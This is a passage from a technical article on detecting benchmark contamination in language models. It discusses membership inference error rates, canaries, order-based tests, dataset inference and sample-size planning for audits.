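This means the results on these test sets are not evidence that the published detectors respond to anything beyond dates and style, although they may. Shi and colleagues reported an average AUC of 0.72 for Min-K% on WikiMIA, and Ke and colleagues also used WikiMIA to compare eight detectors.

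Requiring a low FPR doesn't solve the problem and can make it worse. The captions in LAION-MI were selected so that the training group and the unseen group were hard to tell apart on average. But the unseen captions had been translated into English, and Das and colleagues found that some characters, including Cyrillic letters, were still much more common in the training group. Suppose 8% of training texts contain a character that never appears in the unseen texts, and the rest are indistinguishable from the unseen texts. A blind classifier, which sees only the text, would then have an AUC of only 0.54, but its TPR at 1% FPR would be 8.9%. Checking a control set with a blind classifier should therefore include its TPR at the intended FPR, as well as its AUC.

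Choosing items from just before and just after the training cutoff reduces the mismatch but doesn't eliminate it. For example, research papers from March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain either "GPT-4" or a term from one conference's paper template.

School mathematics changes less from year to year than news or research, so later problems are probably better controls for a mathematics benchmark than later articles are for Wikipedia. Anand recommends using controls that match the benchmark's style and reporting the detector's FPR on them next to the benchmark's flag rate. Controls that match in style may still be easier or harder to predict than the benchmark.

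### Why an accusation needs a different error rate

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that even perfectly matched controls don't show how likely a particular accusation is to be false. Controls show what share of other clean texts the detector flags on one model. When someone accuses a developer of training on a particular text, the relevant FPR is the chance that the detector would flag that text if the developer had trained the model without it.

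Zhang and colleagues use an extreme example to show how much a detector's measured FPR can differ from its chance of wrongly flagging the disputed text. Suppose a model trained without that text has a 50% chance of ending up with a loss of 0 on it and a 50% chance of a loss of 1, while the loss on every other unseen text is always 1. A detector that flags losses below 0.5 would flag none of the other unseen texts used as controls, so its measured FPR would be 0%. But it would have a 50% chance of wrongly flagging the disputed text.

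Retraining the model many times without the disputed text would reveal that chance, but an outsider doesn't know the rest of the training data or the exact procedure, and retraining a large model that many times would be too expensive anyway.

Comparing the published text with its unpublished drafts can also mislead. The drafts share its subject and author, and the model never trained on them, but a final version usually differs from its drafts in quality and structure. Once it is published, other texts also repeat details from it. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling drew Harry Potter's name at random and could just as easily have called the character Leo Osborne. A model that had never trained on the books would still assign the real name a much higher probability, because its training data would include reviews and encyclopedias that mention Harry Potter. Someone comparing the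 two versions would then wrongly conclude that the model had trained on the books.

How serious these objections are depends on what the auditor does with the flags. An auditor who removes flagged questions and recomputes the score needs to know what share of clean questions the detector flags on this model, and can measure that with well-matched controls. The effects of publication also matter less for a benchmark score, because a model that has read discussions of the questions may have an unfair advantage even if it never trained on the benchmark files. Someone who accuses a developer of training on a particular question can't answer the objections so easily. Zhang and colleagues themselves accept membership inference for laboratory research, where researchers can retrain the model, and as a filter before a check that takes more resources.

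### Tests that fix the error rate in advance

A different kind of test avoids the problem by making a random choice before publication. The author prepares N equally likely versions of a text, picks one at random and publishes only that one. Later, the author measures the model's loss on all N versions and flags the published one if it is among the k lowest. If nothing that the model trained on depended on the choice, then

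FPR ≤ k / N.

This holds for any model, including the one in the extreme example, because the published version is equally likely to be any of the N versions, and at most k of them can be among the k lowest. The reasoning is the same as for a conformal p-value, except that here the random draw makes the calibration items interchangeable with the candidate, not just similar to it.

Zhang and colleagues describe three kinds of evidence that meet this standard, at least approximately:

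- **Random canaries.** A canary is a meaningless random string that the author hides in a document. A news site could add a random nine-digit number to an article, which gives a billion possible versions. For an FPR of 1%, the real number would have to be among the ten million with the lowest losses. Other websites are unlikely to quote or discuss a meaningless string, so publishing it has almost no side effects.
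- **Watermarked text.** The author uses a random key to divide the vocabulary into two lists and writes text that slightly favours the words on one of them. A model that trains on the text may pick up the same preference. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments that detected this with high confidence when as little as 5% of the training text had a watermark. A benchmark usually makes up a far smaller share of pretraining data, so this is more promising for fine-tuning.
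- **Verbatim extraction.** If a short prompt makes the model produce a long and unpredictable passage word for word, chance is a very unlikely explanation. The FPR is roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible outputs. This assumes that the plausible outputs are about equally likely and that there are many of them, which isn't true when only "Find m+n" is left of a problem, as in some of Anand's false positives.

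A benchmark's author can add a canary before release, and Cheng and colleagues' DyePack test works on the same principle, using randomly chosen wrong answers. But a canary only shows that the model trained on a copy that contained it, so it can't detect training on questions copied to a forum without it. It also comes too late for a benchmark that is already public.

For single questions, the closest equivalent is a set of held-out twins, which are similar questions that the author keeps secret. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, requires that, without contamination, nobody could guess better than chance which set a question comes from by reading its text alone. Randomly dividing one pool of questions meets this requirement exactly, and commissioning a new set to match an old one meets it approximately. GSM1k, for example, was built to match GSM8K on how often people solved the problems,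 how many steps the solutions took and how large the answers were. Controls from a later date or a different source fail the requirement, and Braun notes that most benchmarks have no suitable twin.

A single twin is not enough to support an accusation about one question, because with two equally likely versions the lowest FPR the test can guarantee is 50%. Guaranteeing 1% requires at least 100 versions, which might be feasible for a mathematics problem if the author draws its numbers at random.

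Correcting for imperfect controls afterwards is also risky. Braun trained classifiers on the internal activations of Pythia models to separate suspect questions from controls, and subtracted an estimate of how much of the separation came from differences in the text. Across different random splits of the data, this estimate varied 1.3 to 1.6 times as much as the test statistic would vary by chance. One result had a p-value of 0.0075, which looked like strong evidence of contamination, but it rose to 0.0745 after he included the uncertainty of the correction.

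### How three methods performed on known training data

*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* shows how often these problems lead to wrong verdicts. The researchers applied three methods to open models and asked whether each model had trained on a particular part of a dataset. Only 201 of the 335 verdicts were correct, or 60%:

| Method | Source of controls | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
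| LLM Dataset Inference | Real unseen items | 105 of 144 (73%) |
| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | Artificial items | 25 of 47 (53%) |
| CoDeC | None, uses a fixed cutoff | 71 of 144 (49%) |

LLM Dataset Inference combines several scores, such as the loss, over many texts and tests whether the suspect texts look more like training data than the controls do. When the controls came from the same source as the suspect texts, it was correct in 28 of 32 cases and had no false positives.

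On real benchmarks, the researchers used the test questions as controls for the practice questions that many benchmarks provide for training. The OLMo 2 models trained on the practice questions of GSM8K but not on those of MMLU or DROP, a reading comprehension benchmark. The method flagged all three sets for all three model sizes, so all six clean cases were false positives, although the nominal FPR was 10%. These six cases come from only two benchmarks, but the method would flag both benchmarks only 1% of the time if they were independent and the true rate were 10%. The false positives probably occurred because practice and test questions differ in difficulty or style. On medical models, by contrast, all ten of the method's errors were misses.

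Post-Hoc Dataset Inference avoids real controls by having a language model write new endings for some of the suspect texts. With only 2,000 texts per dataset, about the size of a benchmark, a classifier could tell the artificial endings from real ones by the text alone, with an AUC between 0.79 and 0.90. The method gave 12 correct verdicts out of 32, fewer than the 16 it would have got by always answering "not trained". When the generator was trained on nearly the whole of each dataset, which is more text than a benchmark can provide, the classifier's AUC dropped to between 0.51 and 0.57 and correct verdicts rose to 23.

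CoDeC seems to detect whether a model is familiar with a type of text, but can't tell which examples of it the model saw. On four datasets from the Pile, it flagged both the training and held-out parts of each for all four Pythia models, so half of its 32 verdicts were false positives. It produced far fewer in Lau and colleagues' comparison, where most unseen datasets were newer than the training data or of a different kind. Its total is also lower because the study counts inconclusive results as incorrect.

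### False positives among close relatives of training items

The held-out parts of the Pile are clean, but they closely resemble text that the models trained on. Individual clean items can also resemble training data, which an average FPR can hide. In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2022) imagine a trial in which an auditor presents flagged images and evidence of a low FPR. The developer responds with new images that resemble the flagged ones and asks the auditor to test them too.

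Rezaei and Liu took the images that each attack classified with the most confidence and searched another public dataset for similar ones that the model had never been trained on. For one CIFAR-10 classifier, LiRA's FPR was 0.034% on ordinary unseen images and about 1.1% on the similar ones. The FPR rose from 0.003% to about 5% for an attack by Watson and colleagues, and from 0.020% to 7.7% for Rezaei and Liu's own earlier attack. The exact ratios are unreliable because the lowest rates rest on very few false positives, but rates of 1% to 8% on similar images would be hard to defend in court.

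Rezaei and Liu compare this to forensic tests in which examiners match bullets to guns. The FPR was 0.02% in a study where the right gun was always among the candidates, and 1.5% in a similar study without that guarantee.

A benchmark may contain clean questions that use the same template as a leaked question but different numbers. Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions leaked, another 50 are clean but closely resemble leaked ones, and the other 900 are clean and unrelated. If a detector flags 0.5% of the unrelated questions and 10% of the similar ones, it produces 4.5 + 5 = 9.5 false positives on average. The FPR over all 950 clean questions is the intended 1%, but a similar question is 20 times as likely as an unrelated one to be wrongly flagged.

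These errors do less harm than others if the auditor only wants a clean benchmark, because training on a near-copy may still have helped the model answer the question. Before claiming that the model trained on a specific question, the auditor should write new variants of it after the model's release and run the detector on those too. If the detector also flags the variants, this suggests that the model trained on something similar, but not that it trained on that question.

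## Judging a whole benchmark instead of single items

An auditor who only wants to know whether a benchmark was in the training data makes one decision about the whole benchmark. The false-positive rate is then the chance of calling a clean benchmark contaminated, which statisticians call the test's significance level. The true-positive rate is the test's power, the chance of detecting contamination when it is present.

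A detector that barely works on single items can work well on a whole benchmark. Suppose contaminated items score 0.1 standard deviations higher than clean ones on average. If both groups have normally distributed scores with the same spread, the AUC is 0.53 and the TPR at 1% FPR is 1.3%. But the average of 1,000 scores has a standard error of 0.032 standard deviations. If all 1,000 items leaked, their expected average would be more than three standard errors above that of clean items.

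### Testing the order of the items

One test needs no clean items for comparison. A published benchmark is usually a file with its items in a fixed order, and a model that trained on the file may have memorised the order along with the text. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) compares the probability a model assigns to the file in its published order with the probability it assigns to shuffled versions. As with the conformal p-values described earlier, the p-value is the published order's rank among all the versions, divided by the number of versions.

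If the benchmark's items were shuffled before release, the published order is a random choice like the canaries that Zhang and colleagues recommend, and the significance level holds for any model that didn't train on the file. But with 99 shuffled versions the p-value can't fall below 0.01, and each version requires another pass through the benchmark. Oren and colleagues therefore also split the file into groups of consecutive items. For each group, they subtract the average log-probability of the shuffled versions from that of the published order. They then use a t-test to check whether the average difference across groups is above zero.

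They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens that included ten test sets of 500 to 1,533 items. The grouped test detected all seven sets that appeared ten or more times in the training data, with p-values below 10⁻¹⁰. It missed all three that appeared once, with p-values of 0.16, 0.46 and 0.48. In further runs, detection became reliable at about four copies of a test set.

The significance level is correct only if the published order is arbitrary. If a file groups similar questions together, a model may assign that order a higher probability without having seen the file. Oren and colleagues excluded 14 of MMLU's test files because their method flagged those files even for models that could not have trained on MMLU. The method also can't detect contamination from reordered copies or from questions scattered across forum posts.

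### Combining weak scores

Dataset inference, one of the three methods compared in the previous section, uses the item scores themselves. Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, calculate 52 scores for each text in a suspect set and in a reference set that the model has never seen. They fit a linear model on half of the texts to learn which scores separate the two sets, then use a t-test on the other half to check whether the combined score still separates them. In their tests with Pythia models on 20 parts of the Pile, about 100 texts were enough to separate the two sets for more than half of the parts, and 1,000 were enough for all of them, at a significance level of 10%.

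Maini and colleagues found no false positives when they compared two sets of unseen texts, but this result is less impressive because their criterion for a positive was strict. They repeated each test on ten random splits and combined the p-values with a formula whose result is never smaller than the largest of the ten, so a false positive would have required all ten p-values to be below 0.1. The objections described earlier also apply to the unpublished drafts they suggest as a reference set.

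*Scaling Up Membership Inference*, by Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), measured how much detection improves when weak scores are combined over more text. For arXiv papers and a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, the AUC was 0.528 for single paragraphs, 0.697 for whole papers and 0.943 for collections of 500 papers. For GitHub code, the AUC was 0.494 for paragraphs and 0.497 for collections of 500 documents. Combining scores didn't help there because averaging reduces noise but can't add a signal that the individual scores lack.

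A benchmark's score can be stable without providing a significance level. Zawalski and colleagues found that about 100 items give a stable CoDeC score. Most unseen datasets scored below 20%, but some scored as high as 60%. Testing more items would make such a high score more precise, but it wouldn't show whether the score came from contamination.

### How many items an audit needs

Most of these experiments compared datasets that the model had trained on in full with datasets it had never seen. A real leak may involve only some of a benchmark's items, and the rest weaken the signal. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) calculates how many items an auditor needs to detect such a partial leak.

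They treat the audited scores as a mixture. Let P₀ be the distribution of scores for clean items, P₁ the distribution for contaminated items, and π the prevalence, or exposed fraction. A randomly chosen item's score then has the distribution

(1 − π) × P₀ + π × P₁.

This assumes that the auditor knows how clean items score on this model, and that training on some items doesn't change the scores of the others. Shihab and colleagues define a detector's efficacy as

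e = |mean contaminated score − mean clean score| / standard deviation of clean scores.

If a fraction π of the items leaked, the average score shifts by π × e clean standard deviations. The average of N clean scores has a standard error of 1/√N in the same units, so the shift is π × e × √N standard errors. A one-sided test at the 5% level calls the benchmark contaminated if the average is more than 1.645 standard errors above the clean mean. For 80% power, the expected average must be a further 0.84 standard errors above that threshold, or 2.486 in total with their rounding. Solving for N gives

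N = (2.486 / (π × e))².

Detectors A, B and C have clean scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so their efficacies are simply their mean contaminated scores. The table assumes that 10% of the benchmark leaked, except in the last row:

| | Detector A | Detector B | Detector C |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| TPR at 1% FPR | 12.8% | 0.3% | 41.2% |
| Efficacy | 1.190 | 0.941 | 1.882 |
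| Items needed, if the clean mean is known | 436 | 698 | 175 |
| Items needed, with 1,000 clean items to estimate it | 774 | 2,311 | 211 |
| Smallest detectable fraction with 1,000 items and a known clean mean | 6.6% | 8.4% | 4.2% |

At 1% FPR, detector B flags fewer contaminated items than random flagging would, but it can still detect contamination in a benchmark of about 700 items. Its scores for contaminated items rarely reach the top of the range for clean items, but they are well above the clean average, and the whole-benchmark test uses only the average. Detector A catches about 40 times as many contaminated items as B at 1% FPR, but B needs only 1.6 times as many items as A for the whole-benchmark test.

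The AUC doesn't predict how many items a detector needs, since all three detectors have the same AUC and B needs four times as many items as C. The TPR at 1% FPR doesn't predict it by itself either. The earlier detector whose contaminated scores have the same mean as the clean ones but twice the spread has a TPR of 12.2% at 1% FPR, almost the same as A's. But its efficacy is zero, so averaging its scores would never reveal a leak, however many items the auditor tested. The ranking of two real detectors can also reverse between the two tasks, as it did for LCS and zlib in Lau and colleagues' comparison of whole datasets and single documents.

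The number of items needed is inversely proportional to the square of the exposed fraction, so detector A needs about 1,750 items if 5% leaked and about 43,600 if 1% did. Anyone who plans to accuse a developer would probably also want a stricter significance level. Tightening it from 5% to 1% raises every item count by 62% when the clean mean is known.

Having to estimate the clean mean also reduces an audit's power. With n clean items for comparison, an audit of N items is only as informative as one with 1/(1/N + 1/n) items and a known clean mean, which is always fewer than n. With 250 clean items, detector A could therefore never reach 80% power at 10% exposure, however large the benchmark.

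A better way of combining the scores can help, but only up to a point. Shihab and colleagues prove that for any test of the same scores

power ≤ significance level + ½ × √((1 + π²ρ²)ᴺ − 1),

where ρ is the standard deviation of the likelihood ratio among clean items. No detector score that is calculated from the same evidence can have an efficacy above ρ. For detector A, ρ is 1.77. If 1% of a 1,000-item benchmark leaked, no test of A's scores at the 5% level could have more than 35% power, and a test of the average would have only about 10%.

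### How well the formula predicted real audits

Shihab and colleagues measured efficacy on one set of texts and used it to predict the power of audits on another, for six pairs of a model and a text source. The predictions explained 83% to 98% of the variation in power across different exposed fractions and sample sizes. However, the exposed and clean texts came from different collections, and a classifier that used only the text separated them with an AUC of about 0.95. The results support the mathematics of averaging scores, but they don't show that training caused the score differences.

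A later experiment removed this problem. For each of 12 combinations of a small model and a text source, 1,400 texts were randomly split into two halves, and the model was trained further on one half. Nine combinations passed the validity checks, including a check that a text-only classifier couldn't tell the halves apart. The next step was planning audits with 20% exposed texts and 250 clean texts for comparison.

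The formula prescribed 14 to 72 items for 80% power, which was too few in all nine cases. Actual power ranged from 1% to 74%. In the eight cases where a sufficient number of items could be estimated, the formula had typically prescribed about 60% of that number.

Errors in measuring efficacy don't seem to explain the shortfall. In a smaller experiment of the same kind, efficacy differed by a factor of at most 1.35 between the planning texts and the audited texts, and the formula was usually still wrong when it used the efficacy of the audited texts. Shihab and colleagues suspect that the normal approximation fails in such small samples and that their significance test is somewhat too cautious, but they didn't test these explanations separately.

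The approximation can fail badly, as it does for detector C when the auditor counts the items flagged at 1% FPR instead of averaging the scores. Each item then scores 1 or 0, and the efficacy is (0.412 − 0.01)/0.0995, or about 4.0. At 10% exposure, the formula gives a sample size of 38 items. But two or more flags would occur in 5.5% of clean samples of that size, so a test at the 5% level must require at least three flags, and its power is then only 30%. An exact calculation gives 109 items, almost three times as many.

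The approximation is better for the larger samples in the table of the three detectors, but it still leaves out the variation that contaminated items add to the scores. If we include this variation, the power at the stated sizes with a known clean mean is 79% for A, 80% for B and 75% for C. Detector C then needs about 208 items for 80% power, so counting its flags is a better test than averaging its scores. The TPR at a low FPR can therefore matter for a whole benchmark too, if the auditor's test uses the flags.

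Shihab and colleagues used simulation to correct the sample sizes. Their planner repeatedly draws scores from known clean and exposed texts, runs the test on them, and finds the smallest sample that reliably reaches 80% power. It then checks that size on separate texts and increases it if necessary. In eight of the nine cases, the planner gave sizes between 30 and 120 items, and actual power was between 78.5% and 92%. In the ninth, where the formula had given 22 items and the audit's power was 1%, the planner gave no size because it couldn't establish that any would be enough.

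### What a negative result rules out

A test may find no evidence of contamination because the benchmark is clean or because the test has too little power to detect the leak. Suppose an auditor uses detector A on 1,000 items with a known clean mean, and thinks the benchmark is equally likely to be clean or to have had 10% of its items leaked. The test has about 98% power against a leak of that size, so a negative result lowers the probability of the leak from 50% to about 2%. If the possible leak involved only 1% of the items, the power would be 10%, and a negative result would lower the probability from 50% to 49%.

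Whether that is good enough depends on the purpose. A 1% leak can raise the score by at most one percentage point, so an auditor who only wants to know whether the score is badly inflated can ignore it. But the result wouldn't support a developer's claim that no test items were in the training data.

Oren and colleagues applied their order test to seven benchmarks on each of five open models, and only one of the 35 p-values was below 0.05. It was 0.001, for Mistral-7B on a set of science questions, which is only just significant after allowing for 35 tests. They had also measured the test's power on deliberately contaminated models, where it missed every test set that appeared only once. Given that power, the models had probably not seen most of the benchmark test sets more than 2 to 10 times, but the results don't rule out a single copy.

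Xiao and Cheng also calculated that their comparison of original questions with paraphrases had 80% power to detect an accuracy difference of 3.4 to 5.0 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. The typical excess among 47 public models was zero, and 95% of the values were at or below 3.5 points. These results are good evidence against large differences in contamination between the models. But the same method detected none of the eight models that had trained on the paraphrases, because those models did no better on the original wording.

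Power therefore depends on the form of the leak as well as its size. Shihab and colleagues trained a 160-million-parameter model on four copies of 200 reading comprehension questions in different forms, with only 138 questions in the paraphrased version. Exposure raised scores by 1.01 clean standard deviations for exact copies, 0.70 for paraphrases and 0.44 for questions with shuffled words. If we treat these values as efficacies, detecting 10% exposure would take about 600, 1,300 and 3,200 items. When the model trained only on the answers, the scores showed no clear effect, so a negative result from such a detector is almost no evidence about whether the answers leaked.

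The method and its implementation also matter. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* reports that dataset inference failed to detect training on one part of the Pile at all four model sizes, although Maini and colleagues had detected training on that part. The later study used four kinds of score instead of 52, which may have reduced the test's power.

An auditor of a closed model usually can't measure efficacy, because that requires items the model is known to have trained on. Shihab and colleagues suggest calculating the smallest detectable fraction of leaked items for several plausible efficacies instead. With 1,000 items and a known clean mean, that fraction is 8% for an efficacy of 1, 31% for 0.25 and 79% for 0.1. The lower efficacies are realistic for ordinary pretraining. The best detector in Duan and colleagues' test on Wikipedia had an AUC of 0.579, which corresponds to an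 efficacy of about 0.28 if the scores are normal with equal spread. An audit of a 1,000-item benchmark would then reach 80% power only if at least 28% of the items had leaked.
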